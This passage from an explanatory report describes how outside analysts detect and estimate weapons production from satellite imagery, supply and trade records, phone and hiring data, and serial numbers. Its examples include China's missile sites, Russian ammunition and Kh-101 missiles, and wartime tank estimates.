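A large intelligence agency could easily staff that. But no public test has shown that software can tell weapons plants from other construction with so few errors. If it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary sites, analysts would have about 6,000 false alarms to check, and the job would need 55 people. If factories went up so fast that every site had to be checked again each month, and the software made new mistakes each time, the job would need more than 600. The search stage would also produce errors. At the 2.5 per cent error rate in Greenwell's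 test, a search of 3 million square kilometres would falsely mark 75,000 square kilometres as construction, an area slightly larger than Ireland.

AI will probably do much of this checking. It would still need evidence to tell one large shed from another, and that evidence often has to come from sources other than the image.

This is why analysts rely on *cueing*, or using one source to decide where to look with another. If a tender notice narrows the search to a district with 200 building sites, the software's 10 per cent error rate produces only 20 false alarms. Cues like this helped outsiders find China's new missile factories and silos.

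### China's missile factories

CNN's *'A new arms race'*, published in November 2025, examined 136 Chinese sites linked to missiles. Of these, 99 were connected with production and 37 were bases of the Rocket Force, the branch that controls China's nuclear missiles. CNN found that 87 of the sites (64 per cent) had expanded, including 65 production sites and 22 bases. Between early 2020 and late 2025, the sites added more than 2 million square metres of floor space. This averages about 23,000 square metres for each site that grew, slightly more than the assembly hall in the earlier example.

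CNN's reporters started with China's two main state-owned missile contractors, traced their subsidiaries and searched government notices for construction projects, rather than scanning the country for suspicious buildings. In one notice they found a project in Shaanxi province belonging to an academy known for making solid-fuel rockets. Other notices gave its size and rough location, which CNN used to work out the exact coordinates. Satellite images of the site already showed blast walls like those at other missile plants. In all, CNN found more than a dozen facilities that nobody had publicly reported before.

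Reporters then measured how much floor space each site had added each year and looked for clues to its purpose. Some sites had missile parts in the open, and many had tall banks of earth or concrete around their buildings to contain explosions. Others looked ordinary. Satellite images of a test site in the mountains near Xi'an showed little about its purpose, but a notice linked it to a missile contractor's subsidiary and a university under American sanctions.

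CNN's evidence clearly shows that the sites exist and where they are, and gives a fairly good picture of how fast they are being built. The rate of expansion at production sites nearly doubled in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The evidence on output is much weaker. Some of the floor space belongs to research and testing centres, and a new hall may be half empty or replace an older one. Experts told CNN that the extra space could lead to exponential growth in production, but floor area cannot show whether it has. The total would also be easier to interpret with a figure for how fast ordinary Chinese factories grew over the same years.

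The method finds only plants that belong to known missile firms and appear in public records. It would probably miss a drone factory that belonged to a new company or a carmaker, especially if the government stopped publishing the notices. Such a factory might also be harder to recognize, because drones with small warheads may need fewer blast walls than missiles do and could be assembled well away from the explosives.

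### How outsiders found the silo fields

In the summer of 2021, independent researchers found three large fields of what appeared to be missile silos in northern China. The Washington Post (2021) made the first one public on 30 June. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth had spent weeks studying satellite images from Planet and found 119 nearly identical construction sites in the desert near Yumen. Lewis said major excavation had begun early that year, probably after months of preparation.

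Work had been visible for longer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (2021), the first 11 shelters went up at Yumen between March and October 2020. So the public learned of the field between eight and 15 months after the first shelter appeared, and about half a year after the main digging started.

The Rocket Force began building its first suspected silo at Jilantai in 2016 and four more in 2018, and crews covered the holes with distinctive shelters while they worked. Kristensen described the four newer silos in September 2019, so when similar shelters later appeared in the desert at Yumen, researchers had some idea of what they were. Within a month of the Yumen field becoming public, Matt Korda and Kristensen identified a second field (The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor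 Of Ten*), and soon researchers knew of three fields with about 300 apparent silos between them.

American intelligence may well have known about the silos before the public did. In April 2021, more than two months before the news broke, the admiral in charge of American nuclear forces told Congress of a "breathtaking expansion" in China. His command also quickly confirmed the researchers' discoveries, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Neither fact shows when the government first saw the silos, so the delay of eight to 15 months applies only to public knowledge.

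A silo field is also one of the easier things to find. The sites at Yumen looked alike and stood about two miles apart in a regular grid on empty desert. Even so, a pattern can mislead. The Federation of American Scientists found another Chinese site with similar spacing, but sharper images showed that it was a wind farm. A new factory on the edge of an industrial city would have no such grid, and if it were the first of a new type of automated plant, analysts would have no earlier example to help them recognize it, as Jilantai did for the silos.

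After the discovery, the federation's analysts could easily track the work and saw progress almost every week. By late 2021, crews had removed more than 40 of the shelters, which strengthened the case that there were silos underneath. The analysts still could not say how many missiles China would put in them. Lewis thought China might move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would not know which to hit.

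The delay did little harm in this case because the silos were still years from being fully operational when researchers found them. A delay of eight to 15 months would matter far more with automated factories. A plant that took six months to build could have been producing for two to nine months by the time anyone noticed it. If the sector doubled in size every year, it might have grown by 60 to 140 per cent during the delay.

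### What a roof hides

Once the roof is on, an image shows how large a building is but not how many machines are inside, how many hours they run or what they make. Radar, however, can penetrate some roofs. In July 2021 the radar company Capella Space imaged one of the inflatable domes at Yumen, and analysts could see the outlines of structures inside, though little was clear apart from the frame of the airlock. But radar passes through fabric far more easily than through the metal roof of a typical factory.

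Covering a site is not proof of bad intent. The Yumen shelters hid the work from spy satellites, but they also kept out sandstorms and let crews pour concrete in winter, when temperatures can fall below −25°C.

The traffic, the power supply and any outdoor equipment remain visible. Automation removes one familiar clue, the workers' cars parked outside. Lorries still have to bring in parts and take away products, but an analyst would need frequent, sharp images to count them and could not see what closed lorries carry.

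AI data centres are easier to assess from space than drone factories because their cooling equipment is visible outside. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of the largest ones from satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so it needs rows of large cooling units, which analysts can count and measure from above. They can then estimate how much computing the site could support, but not how much it is doing. A drone factory uses much less power for its size and has no outdoor equipment that corresponds so closely to its output. Epoch AI also mostly studies companies that announce their projects and file permits, which a government building in secret would not do.

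Outsiders also need permission to see the pictures. In March 2025 the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to the American commercial images it had been sharing with the country. Large powers with their own satellites can ignore such restrictions, but smaller states, journalists and researchers often cannot. They could still use the free Sentinel images, which are good enough to show that something large has been built. They would need sharper pictures to identify it, and a government can withhold those most easily.

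## What energy, materials, parts and hiring reveal

Even if a roof hides a factory's machines, the factory still has to buy electricity, metal and parts, and its suppliers keep records of what they deliver. Input-output tables show roughly what each kind of factory needs, so an analyst with the delivery records could in principle estimate production. But the same suppliers serve thousands of ordinary customers, and a government can withhold many of the records.

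| Input | Who records it | Usual delay | How a state can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and heat | Grid and market operators; satellites | Days for market data, months for national totals | Stop publishing; generate power on site |
| Steel and aluminium | Mills, railways, statistical offices | One to three months | Hide buyers' names; use state-owned mills |
| Rare-earth magnets | Refiners, customs offices, price-reporting firms | Weeks to months | Buy from domestic makers |
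| Precision gearboxes and actuators | Manufacturers, customs offices | Months | Make them in-house; customs codes already lump them with ordinary gears and motors |
| Batteries | Manufacturers, customs offices | Weeks to months | Order through carmakers |
| Machine tools | Exporters' customs and licensing offices | Weeks for customs data; licences often stay confidential | Buy through third countries |
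| Explosives precursors | Chemical firms, railways, exporters' customs offices | Weeks to months | Stockpile; switch raw materials |

### When extra demand stands out

Extra demand for an input reveals a surge only if it is large compared with the normal variation in that input's market. If a country's steel use rises or falls by 3 per cent in an ordinary year, nobody will notice a weapons programme that adds half a per cent, but one that adds 10 per cent will be hard to miss. An increase too small to notice in national figures can still be obvious at a single factory's railway siding.

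Russian oleum, a concentrated form of sulphuric acid used to make TNT and other explosives, is a good example. *Disassembling the Russian War Machine* (Risinger, Shkurenko and colleagues, 2025) traced Russian military supplies through railway cargo records and found that oleum deliveries to a group of heavy arms-industry sites had risen from 3,300 to 8,100 tonnes. Anyone who could see those deliveries would have known that something had changed. But the increase would have been hard to notice in national production figures, because the extra 4,800 tonnes were only about 0.03 per cent of the nearly 16 million tonnes of sulphuric acid that Russia makes a year.

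The threshold for calling activity abnormal depends on how many false alarms an analyst can tolerate. Small Wars Journal's *Fire Detection as a Proxy for Combat* (2026) describes a strict version of the test, which The Economist used to distinguish fires caused by fighting in Ukraine from ordinary ones. The magazine trained 100 models on pre-war fire patterns and counted fires as war-related only when at least 95 of the models classified them as above normal. Analysts could do the same with power or freight if they had records from before the surge. A state could defeat the test by expanding slowly enough that its early production became part of what looked normal.

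### A million robots, and a hundred million

Humanoid robots are a useful test case because most of their motors need strong magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March* forecasts about 4 kg of these magnets in each advanced robot. The research firm's earlier note, *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets*, calculates that 10 billion humanoids would take 186 times the world's yearly magnet output, which means one year's output would supply about 54 million robots.

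The battery and electricity figures in the table below are rougher. They are based on the assumption that each robot has a 2 kWh battery, about a thirtieth the size of an electric car's, and draws 500 watts on average, day and night. The comparisons use annual world battery production of at least 1,000 GWh and annual Chinese electricity use of about 10,000 TWh.

| Needed for a year's production | 1 million robots | 100 million robots |
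|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 4,000 tonnes, or 1.9% of world output | 400,000 tonnes, or 1.9 times world output |
| Batteries | 2 GWh, or at most 0.2% of world output | 200 GWh, or at most 20% of world output |
| Electricity to run them for a year | 4.4 TWh, or 0.04% of Chinese use | 440 TWh, or about 4% of Chinese use |

A million robots a year would be too small to notice in any of the three totals. Ordinary growth in a single use of magnets is already a large fraction of what they would need. The Chinese metals-data firm SMM projects in *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* that industrial robots will use about 18,300 tonnes of magnets in 2026, some 1,500 tonnes more than the year before. Prices would not reveal much either. According to Katusa Research, an investors' newsletter, the main rare-earth ingredient nearly doubled in price between July 2025 and early 2026, even though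 humanoids were using well under 1 per cent of the world's magnets.

Electricity demand is just as noisy. Enerdata's *Russia's power consumption drops* reports that demand on Russia's main grid fell by 0.8 per cent in 2025, to 1,161 TWh, but by only 0.3 per cent after correcting for the weather. An unusually warm year therefore changed Russian demand by nearly 6 TWh, more electricity than a million robots would use.

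Growth in the civilian robot market would also help hide a build-up. Traders quoted in Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* expect firms to make 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids in 2026 and 890,000 in 2030. Forecasts for later years differ so widely that it is unclear what a normal level of production would be. Alden, in *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, cites both a pessimistic Goldman Sachs scenario of 700,000 robots a year by 2035 and Elon Musk's prediction of 10 billion humanoids by 2040. An analyst who saw an extra million robots' worth of orders around 2030 could reasonably conclude that civilian demand had grown a little sooner than forecast.

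If a state made 100 million robots a year, its demand for magnets would be impossible to miss. World magnet output would have to almost triple to supply both the robots and existing customers, and new mines and refineries would be visible well before the robots were. Battery demand would probably stand out too. Electricity use would be a less clear sign, because the extra 4 per cent is about how much Chinese demand grows in an ordinary year. But electricity use depends on how many robots are running, while magnet use depends on how many are made each year, so a second and third year of production at that rate would double and triple the power needed.

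A state that planned ahead could make its demand for magnets less revealing. Adamas Intelligence says robot makers could use other magnet materials, or motors without permanent magnets, but would then need more copper. The copper market is far bigger. A billion humanoids would need only about 6 per cent of today's yearly copper demand, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate reported by Katusa Research. But the alternative motors are heavier for the same power, which matters a good deal in a robot that has to carry the motors in its joints.

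Steel and aluminium are even worse indicators. A million 60 kg robots made entirely of aluminium would use less than 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output. The factory buildings would need much more metal, but so do the thousands of ordinary buildings that go up at the same time. The metal may also be ordered before a building has a military purpose. According to CSIS, an American think tank, Russia set up its drone factory at Yelabuga in two buildings that were already under construction. The order for their steel would have looked civilian.

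A programme building a million humanoid robots a year would be easier to detect through the parts that few other products need. Argus Media's figure of more than 40 servo motors per humanoid implies over 40 million motors a year, many of them with a precision gearbox. SMM's projection for 2026 implies about 915,000 industrial robots, which would need 5.5 million joints at six each. The humanoid programme would take 2 per cent of the world's magnets but need about seven times as many precision joints as the whole industrial-robot sector in SMM's model. Independent gearbox makers would almost certainly notice. A state that owned its gearbox makers could keep them quiet, but it would first have to equip them with specialised grinding machines, which investigators could look for next.

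### Gunpowder counted from both ends

Importing and exporting countries both record their trade, so a country that stops publishing its import figures cannot hide what its suppliers report. Russia stopped releasing detailed customs figures after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and outsiders have since relied mostly on its trading partners' figures.

They have focused on nitrocellulose, the main ingredient of gunpowder, which chemical plants usually make from cotton or wood pulp. According to Nordot, the Japanese broadcaster NHK found in Chinese customs data that China exported almost no nitrocellulose to Russia from 2015 to 2021, then just over 700 tonnes in 2022 and more than 1,300 in 2023. Jamestown Foundation's *Assessment of Gunpowder and Explosives Manufacturing in Russia* shows a consistent pattern, with Russian imports from all countries rising by 1,200 tonnes between 2021 and 2023. This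 is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the Jamestown table draws on a UN database that has had to rely on exporting countries' reports since the invasion.

Other reporters followed the material through middlemen. The Moscow Times (2024) used UN data to show that Turkey bought nearly 70 per cent of its nitrocellulose from Germany, the Czech Republic, Italy and Spain. Turkish firms had probably resold some of it to Russia, which was paying more than $4 a kilogram in 2023, up from $2.90 in 2021. OCCRP's *Central Asian Cotton Powers Russia's Sanctioned Gunpowder Plants* used a commercial trade database to show that an Uzbek plant had sent cotton pulp worth over $2.2 million directly to gunpowder works in Kazan and Perm. It also used Russian tax documents to show that three importers were selling to military plants.

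Estimating the number of shells from tonnes of pulp is much harder. The Jamestown assessment assumes that one tonne of imported pulp yields about 1.5 tonnes of nitrocellulose, then adds the nitrocellulose that Russia imports ready-made. It also assumes that 10 per cent of the total goes into gunpowder and that shell production rises in line with powder. Supply averaged about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2016–2021 and 11,500 in 2022–2024. On these assumptions, shell production would have roughly doubled, from 1.1 million a year to at most 2.2 million.

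The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* gives a much higher estimate of Russian output, about 7 million rounds in 2025, more than 17 times the 2021 level. Part of the gap arises because the Estonian total covers a later year and includes mortar rounds and rockets. The 2021 baselines also differ, since a seventeenfold rise to 7 million implies only about 400,000 rounds that year, well below Jamestown's 1.1 million. But the Estonian figure for howitzer shells alone is 3.4 million, about 50% higher than Jamestown's upper figure for shells of all types.

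Nobody can say for certain which figure is right without Russian archives, but the Estonian one looks closer. UNITED24 Media's *This Russian factory shouldn't exist* cites internal Russian documents that put 2025 deliveries of 120 mm mortar rounds at 1.96 million. The Estonian figure is 2.3 million for that calibre and one other.

The weakest of Jamestown's four steps is probably the assumption that a fixed 10 per cent of nitrocellulose goes to military use. That figure is rounded up slightly from peacetime practice in Germany and the United States, where most nitrocellulose goes into paints, inks and other civilian products. A government at war can divert nitrocellulose from paint makers to gunpowder. If the military share had risen from 10 to 20 per cent while total supply doubled, gunpowder output would have quadrupled. Import figures also leave out anything Russia makes from its own raw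 materials, and the Estonians think it has very likely learned to make nitrocellulose from domestic wood and flax.

That would also help to explain why the supply calculated from imports fell by almost a third in 2024. If the mortar figures are right, reading this fall as a cut in ammunition production would have been a serious mistake, because deliveries rose by 37 per cent the following year.

### National totals and tank steel

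An earlier attempt went wrong by using totals that were too broad. In *Third Quarter Arms Production Undermines the Kremlin's Narrative*, Luzin (2023) argued that Russian arms production had grown much less than Moscow claimed. Electricity generation had risen by less than half a per cent year on year, cellulose production was down slightly, and rail freight in the category that includes manufactured goods had fallen. Luzin reasoned that a massive increase in arms output would have raised electricity generation more.

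By the signal-to-noise rule, a rise in military production need not have shown up in Luzin's freight data. Risinger and colleagues later traced about 0.7 million tonnes of unnamed cargo, probably tanks and other equipment, that military or concealed parties sent or received in 2023. Luzin's freight category came to 88.5 million tonnes in the period he studied, so even a doubling of the military cargo would have changed it by less than 1 per cent. Official indices for narrower industries did show a jump, with fabricated metal products, which include shells, up by 30 per cent. Luzin gave these less weight because inflation can distort figures based on roubles. His concern was fair, but the narrower indices correctly indicated that military production was rising.

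Records for a single site can also mislead. Nizhny Tagil in the Urals is home to Uralvagonzavod, Russia's largest tank maker. Risinger and colleagues found that steel deliveries to the town's arms cluster fell from 360,000 tonnes in 2021 to 240,000 in 2023. Shipments out of the cluster that were most likely military equipment tripled from 12,000 tonnes in 2022 to 37,000 in 2023, so an analyst who had only the steel figures would have reported a slump while these shipments were rising.

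Risinger and colleagues think Uralvagonzavod had begun buying parts that other firms had already shaped, so that it could concentrate on final assembly. Refurbishment probably mattered too, since an old tank already contains most of its steel. Over three years the factory received 34,000 tonnes of equipment from storage bases.

An unusual input can sometimes reveal a production surge better than an obvious one. Arms makers use newsprint as packing, and deliveries of it to a missile plant in Yekaterinburg rose from 480 to 1,172 tonnes in 2024. Risinger and colleagues call this only tangential evidence, but a planner trying to hide a surge would probably think to conceal steel deliveries before newsprint deliveries.

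### Snow, phones and job advertisements

Other clues come from a plant's operation rather than its purchases. In *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory*, Albright, Burkhard and Cheng describe a November 2023 satellite image of the Alabuga zone at Yelabuga under snow. Every visible roof was thickly covered except those of the two buildings where Russia makes Iranian-designed attack drones, and they inferred that heat from inside had melted the snow. So even an assembly hall can be warm enough to show, at least in a Russian winter, though better insulation would have kept the snow in place. But they could not tell from the bare roofs how many drones the plant was making, and they already knew from the White House and leaked documents which buildings to look at.

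In heavy industry, heat can also show which equipment is running. Meduza's *What really happens after Ukraine strikes a Russian oil refinery* (2026) explains that a refinery's processing units stay hot around the clock and cool when they stop. Only a sharp thermal image can distinguish individual units, and the free fire-monitoring data that most outsiders use are too coarse.

Electricity data can be public even in wartime. The administrator of Russia's wholesale power market publishes daily trading figures by region, which journalists used to follow a power crisis in occupied Crimea. Meduza's *Electricity consumption in occupied Crimea nearly halves in July amid blackouts* (2026) reports that consumption in Sevastopol was 22 per cent lower in the first 20 days of July 2026 than a year earlier. A change of that size in a small region is visible within weeks. A new smelter might show up in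 the same way, but a drone plant beside a large city would not.

Phones give a more direct measure of activity. In May 2025 The Economist reported on data from a Western firm that counts phones and other electronic devices at industrial sites. The data capture perhaps 2 to 10 per cent of the devices present, enough to show changes over time if that share stays steady. At the Omsk tank plant, according to UNITED24 Media's *The Economist Unveils Extensive Expansion of Russia's Defense Industry*, activity rose slightly before the invasion, dipped, then surged, and has been particularly high since mid-2023. In Biysk, a centre of explosives production, daily traffic between homes and industrial districts rose by 19 per cent in 2023, and new clusters of runners and cyclists appeared on the fitness app Strava. Automated plants would leave much less evidence of this kind because they employ fewer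 people.

Job advertisements are public almost as soon as an employer posts them. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, collected more than 577,000 vacancies that 1,266 defence companies had posted on one recruitment site since January 2022. According to Meduza's summary, *Russian defense companies have started cutting wages and hiring fewer employees* (2025), hiring peaked in August 2022, when these firms accounted for nearly 2 per cent of all listings. The surge was therefore visible in job advertisements within about six months of the invasion of Ukraine.

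Job vacancies were a poor guide to Russian ammunition production in 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russian defense salaries fall in first since Ukraine invasion* (2025) reports that defense companies posted 34,500 vacancies that summer, down from 52,000 a year earlier. Ammunition production was nonetheless very high that year. Vacancies show how fast a workforce is growing or turning over, so they fall once a plant is fully staffed, however much it makes.

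A single job advertisement can also reveal a factory's equipment. One posting for the Novator missile plant in Yekaterinburg mentioned lathes from two German firms, GDW and Weiler, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian weapons manufacturer found to be using German machinery for missile production* (2025). Such advertisements may be the best available evidence of machine tools, because a factory can use a lathe for decades and trade data for the years of peak production may not show its purchase.

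### Stockpiles, home suppliers and export controls

A state that expects to need an input can buy it early. Russian companies usually hold enough cotton pulp and nitrocellulose for a year to 18 months, according to the Jamestown assessment. They could therefore double their use for that long without buying more than usual.

Stockpiling increases purchases, but a patient buyer can make the increase less noticeable by spreading it over several years. Magnets for a million robots, bought over five years, would add about 0.4 per cent to annual world demand, but magnets for 100 million, bought over ten years, would still take nearly a fifth of each year's output. A small increase is also hard to interpret, even when somebody notices it. S&P Global's *Navigating sanctions evasion* (2024) found that Russian imports of items critical for military equipment rose by 21 per cent in 2021, the year before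 the invasion of Ukraine. That rise may reflect recovery from the pandemic, which had depressed trade everywhere in 2020, rather than preparation for war.

A country that buys at home leaves no foreign record of the purchase. This matters most for China, which makes the great majority of the world's rare-earth magnets and could supply its own robot factories without any customs declarations. A rival might still notice a fall in China's magnet exports, but Beijing has restricted rare-earth exports for other reasons and could say it was doing so again. Domestic purchases of explosives precursors are easy to hide because so much of the trade is civilian. By volume, about 95 per cent of Russian shipments of explosives and their chemical ingredients go to mines, farms and other buyers with no known link to the arms industry. If the arms industry doubled its purchases, total shipments would rise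 by only about 5 per cent.

Export controls, by contrast, create records. A firm that applies for a licence has to name the product, the buyer and the intended use, and the licensing government can compare applications across many firms. Controls also push buyers into roundabout routes that cost more, as with the Turkish nitrocellulose. But they give sellers a reason to keep their sales out of the statistics. Russian drone makers buy Chinese optical fibre, which some attack drones unreel behind them so that jamming cannot cut the link to the pilot. Customs data showed 328,000 miles of fibre-optic cable going from China to Russia in August 2025, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed by Euromaidan Press. That figure may be too low, because reporters who posed as Russian buyers for The Insider's *How much are drone coils these days?* found that most of the Chinese suppliers named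 on invoices did not appear in recent customs data.

Governments can also restrict access to their procurement records, but this doesn't always work. In December 2020, Russia tightened the secrecy of military procurement and moved tenders to a database open only to vetted companies. Officials at military construction firms kept posting secret papers in the older public databases, according to Meduza's *Behind closed blast doors* (2025). Two news organisations, Danwatch and Der Spiegel, found more than two million documents, including detailed blueprints of nuclear missile bases near Yasny (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Vast Nuclear Modernization Exposed in 'Unprecedented' Security Breach*, 2025). A fast build-up would involve many more contractors than a slow one, and any of them could make the same mistake.

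Redaction can even help investigators. In the railway records that Risinger and colleagues used, the sender or receiver was hidden for 94 per cent of the explosive cargo linked to military or concealed parties, but the stations were still visible. Large amounts set off from around Nakhodka, a Pacific port area near North Korea, with Russia listed as the country of origin. This traffic grew from 130,000 tonnes in 2023 to 244,000 in 2024, when it made up 52 per cent of all the explosives reaching known Russian arsenals. Cargo openly declared as North Korean totalled only 7,000 tonnes in more than four years.

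## How output is counted from the weapons themselves

Manufacturers number their products so that they can trace faults and supply the right spare parts. A rival that gets hold of a few finished weapons can use those numbers to estimate how many the factory has made, without seeing the factory or knowing what it buys.

American analysts in London began developing this method in early 1943, as Ruggles and Brodie recount in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947). Ordinary intelligence on German industry was poor at the time. Spies and prisoners had supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for almost any output figure, and usually chose one that seemed reasonable.

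The analysts began with tyres. British experts had recorded the markings on about 2,000 of them, from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps captured in North Africa. Each tyre had its maker's name, a serial number and a two-letter date code. The codes were meant to hide a tyre's age from customers, so some were easy to break. Dunlop's letters for the twelve months, for instance, were "Dunlop Arbeit" spelled backwards. Once the analysts had dated the tyres, they could see how far the serial numbers advanced each month. A July 1944 study put production in early 1943 at 175,500 tyres a month, and German records later showed an average of 186,100 a month for that year. Other Allied estimates had ranged from 900,000 to 1.2 million a month.

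For tanks, the analysts collected about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from captured documents such as log books and repair records. The numbers were harder to interpret because the Germans gave each model its own blocks of 100 numbers and often left the end of a block unused. The analysts found that 42 per cent of the Mark II numbers fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10 per cent in the last, and they corrected for the gaps. Gearbox numbers ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank, so one or two newly captured tanks were enough to update an estimate.

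### From the highest number to the total

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total *N*, and an army captures *k* of them at random. If *m* is the highest number on a captured tank, *N* must be at least *m* and is probably somewhat larger. The standard estimate is:

*N = m + m/k − 1*

For example, say four captured tanks have the numbers 37, 112, 158 and 240. The 236 unseen numbers below 240 fall into four gaps, one below 37 and three between the captured numbers, averaging 59 numbers each. The gap above 240 should be about as long, so the estimate is 240 + 59, or 299. In general, if *m* is the highest of *k* captured numbers, the *m − k* unseen numbers below it fall into *k* gaps, and the average gap is *m/k − 1*.

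In *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021) derive the same formula from the probability of each possible value of *m* for a given *N*. On average, *m* equals *k(N + 1)/(k + 1)*, and solving this for *N* gives the estimate.

The formula assumes that the numbers run consecutively from 1 and that every tank built so far is equally likely to turn up. German chassis numbers had gaps, and captured tanks were not a random sample. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) calls the random-sampling assumption tenuous here but notes that the estimates were good anyway. If analysts do not know the first number in the series, they can use the spread between the lowest and highest numbers observed. Clark and colleagues multiply the spread by *1 + 2/(k − 1)* and subtract 1, which gives about 337 for the four tanks above.

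The estimate improves quickly with more captures. After *k* captures, its typical error, or standard deviation, is about *1/√(k(k + 2))* of the true total, according to *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026).

| Numbers seen | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

Doubling the average serial number would also give a fair estimate of the total, but it would need about 150 numbers to be as accurate as this formula is with 20. Estimates from small samples can still be far off. If the factory had built 507 tanks, there would be a one in 20 chance that four tanks captured at random all had numbers of 240 or below.

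Monthly output is harder to estimate than the total, because it is the difference between two totals. Suppose analysts estimate from 20 numbers that a factory had built 1,000 tanks by June, and from 20 more that it had built 1,200 by July. Each total has a typical error of about 5 per cent, but the difference of 200 has a typical error of about 75. Dates on tyres and other parts were useful here because they showed directly which numbers belonged to which month.

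### What the German records showed

After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the estimates with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry. They report both the estimated and the German figures for monthly tank production on three dates. The estimate ratio is the estimate divided by the German figure.

| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence | German records | Ratio, serial numbers | Ratio, conventional |
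|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 | 1.39 | 8.2 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 | 0.90 | 5.7 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 | 0.96 | 4.5 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to conventional intelligence, whose figures come from a joint British and American paper of August 1942. The serial-number team did not start work until 1943 and had far more captured equipment to study. Its estimate for June 1940 was accurate but came more than two years too late to serve as a warning. The delays later became much shorter. The team knew the November 1944 output of the Panther, a German tank, by January 1945, and its rocket estimates were only about two weeks behind production.

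Analysts could also estimate production from very few captured tanks, as they did with the Panther. Shortly before D-Day, British and American troops had met only one Panther, but there were rumours of large-scale production. The analysts examined that tank and another that the Russians had captured, and recorded the mould numbers on their rubber tyres. For one tyre maker, the highest mould number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about three, so they estimated that it had 80 moulds. British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could make. After allowing for replacement wheels, the analysts estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, close to the true figure of 276.

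That estimate was right because tanks were leaving the factories about as fast as the wheel makers could supply them. The same kind of reasoning failed for the V-1 flying bomb. Analysts estimated from serial numbers on its components that Germany had built 18,000 in June and July 1944. Their count of the components was correct, but Germany had probably finished no more than 6,000 bombs because the assembly plants were short of sheet metal.

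Estimates fell far short when collectors did not see or record many of the weapons. The first report on the V-2 rocket put total production at at least 670, when Germany had built 1,900. Many of the early rockets had a separate series of numbers and were used up in tests. The next four estimates were within 17 per cent of the true figure, and two were exactly right. Field teams neglected to record the markings on assault guns, so output for 1942 was underestimated by 71 per cent. Ruggles and Brodie mention one collector who was known for favouring Panther tanks.

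### Dating missiles over Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine has given analysts a steady supply of wreckage. The most informative early evidence came from the Kh-101, a cruise missile launched by Russian bombers. Long War Journal's *Estimating Russia's Kh-101 Production Capacity* (2022) explains the missile's 13-digit serial number. In 3152634211001, for example, 315 is the code for Raduga, which makes the missile, and 263 is the version. The next two digits, 4 and 2, stand for the fourth quarter of 2022, 11 is the batch, and 001 is the missile's place in the batch.

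Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) describes two Kh-101s from an attack on 23 November that year. Russia made one between July and September and the other in October or November, so it was still producing the missile despite sanctions. Investigators examined seven more a year later. Russia had fired three within two months of making them, and another three within three months.

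Long War Journal used data from 16 downed missiles to work out a minimum production rate. Between the second quarter of 2018 and November 2022, Raduga completed at least 20 batches and started two others. One missile was the 20th in its batch, so if every completed batch had at least 20, Russia built at least 402 missiles in 1,698 days, or about seven a month. Some analysts had thought it could make only three a month.

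The underlying records, FDD's *Data From Downed Kh-101 ALCMs*, include only six complete serial numbers. The highest place recorded for a missile within its batch was 20. Applying the tank formula to these places gives about 22 missiles a batch, which would raise the total to around 450. The bigger uncertainty is whether Russia made other batches that don't appear in the sample.

Ukrainian officials thought production was higher. The defence minister said Russia had built 120 Kh-101s between late February and mid-November 2022, about 13 a month. Less than a month later, the deputy head of military intelligence put the number built since the invasion at 240, about 25 a month.

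Later estimates are higher still, but do not agree much better. Documents described by UNITED24 Media show a plan for at least 633 missiles in 2025, or about 53 a month. In June 2026 a Ukrainian weapons researcher put output at 40 to 50 a month (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia's Kh-101 missiles become deadlier, debris analysis shows*, 2026). By November, HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, reported a monthly plan of more than 80, although some batches had gone back to the factory with defects (h.ua, *Росія нарощує запаси ракет і випускає понад 200 одиниць на місяць*, 2026). Part of the gap may be the difference between planned missiles and working ones.

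### Why Russia did not run out

In March 2022, a senior Pentagon official said that Russia was running low on cruise missiles, particularly air-launched ones. Other analysts made similar claims about its precision weapons in April. Russia fired far fewer missiles as the year went on, which suggests that its stocks were falling, but it never ran out. In October 2026, HUR estimated that Russia had up to 700 ballistic missiles and several thousand cruise missiles, and could make more than 200 missiles a month. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026) reports HUR's view that Russia's attacks had not reduced the stock.

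Predicting when a country will run out of a missile requires estimates of its opening stock, rate of use and rate of production. Ukraine could observe launches fairly well, but the estimates of Russian production circulating in 2022 included three, 13 and 25 Kh-101 missiles a month. Suppose Russia started with 144, the Ukrainian defence minister's figure, and fired 20 a month. If it made three a month, it would run out in less than nine months. If it made 13, the missiles would last about 21 months, and if it made 25, they would never run out.

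Russia's opening stock of missiles was uncertain too. Long War Journal suspected that 144 was only the number Russia was willing to use in Ukraine, since most analysts believed it was holding some back for a possible war with NATO. Russia had also probably stockpiled foreign microchips before the invasion, and it continued to smuggle them in afterwards.

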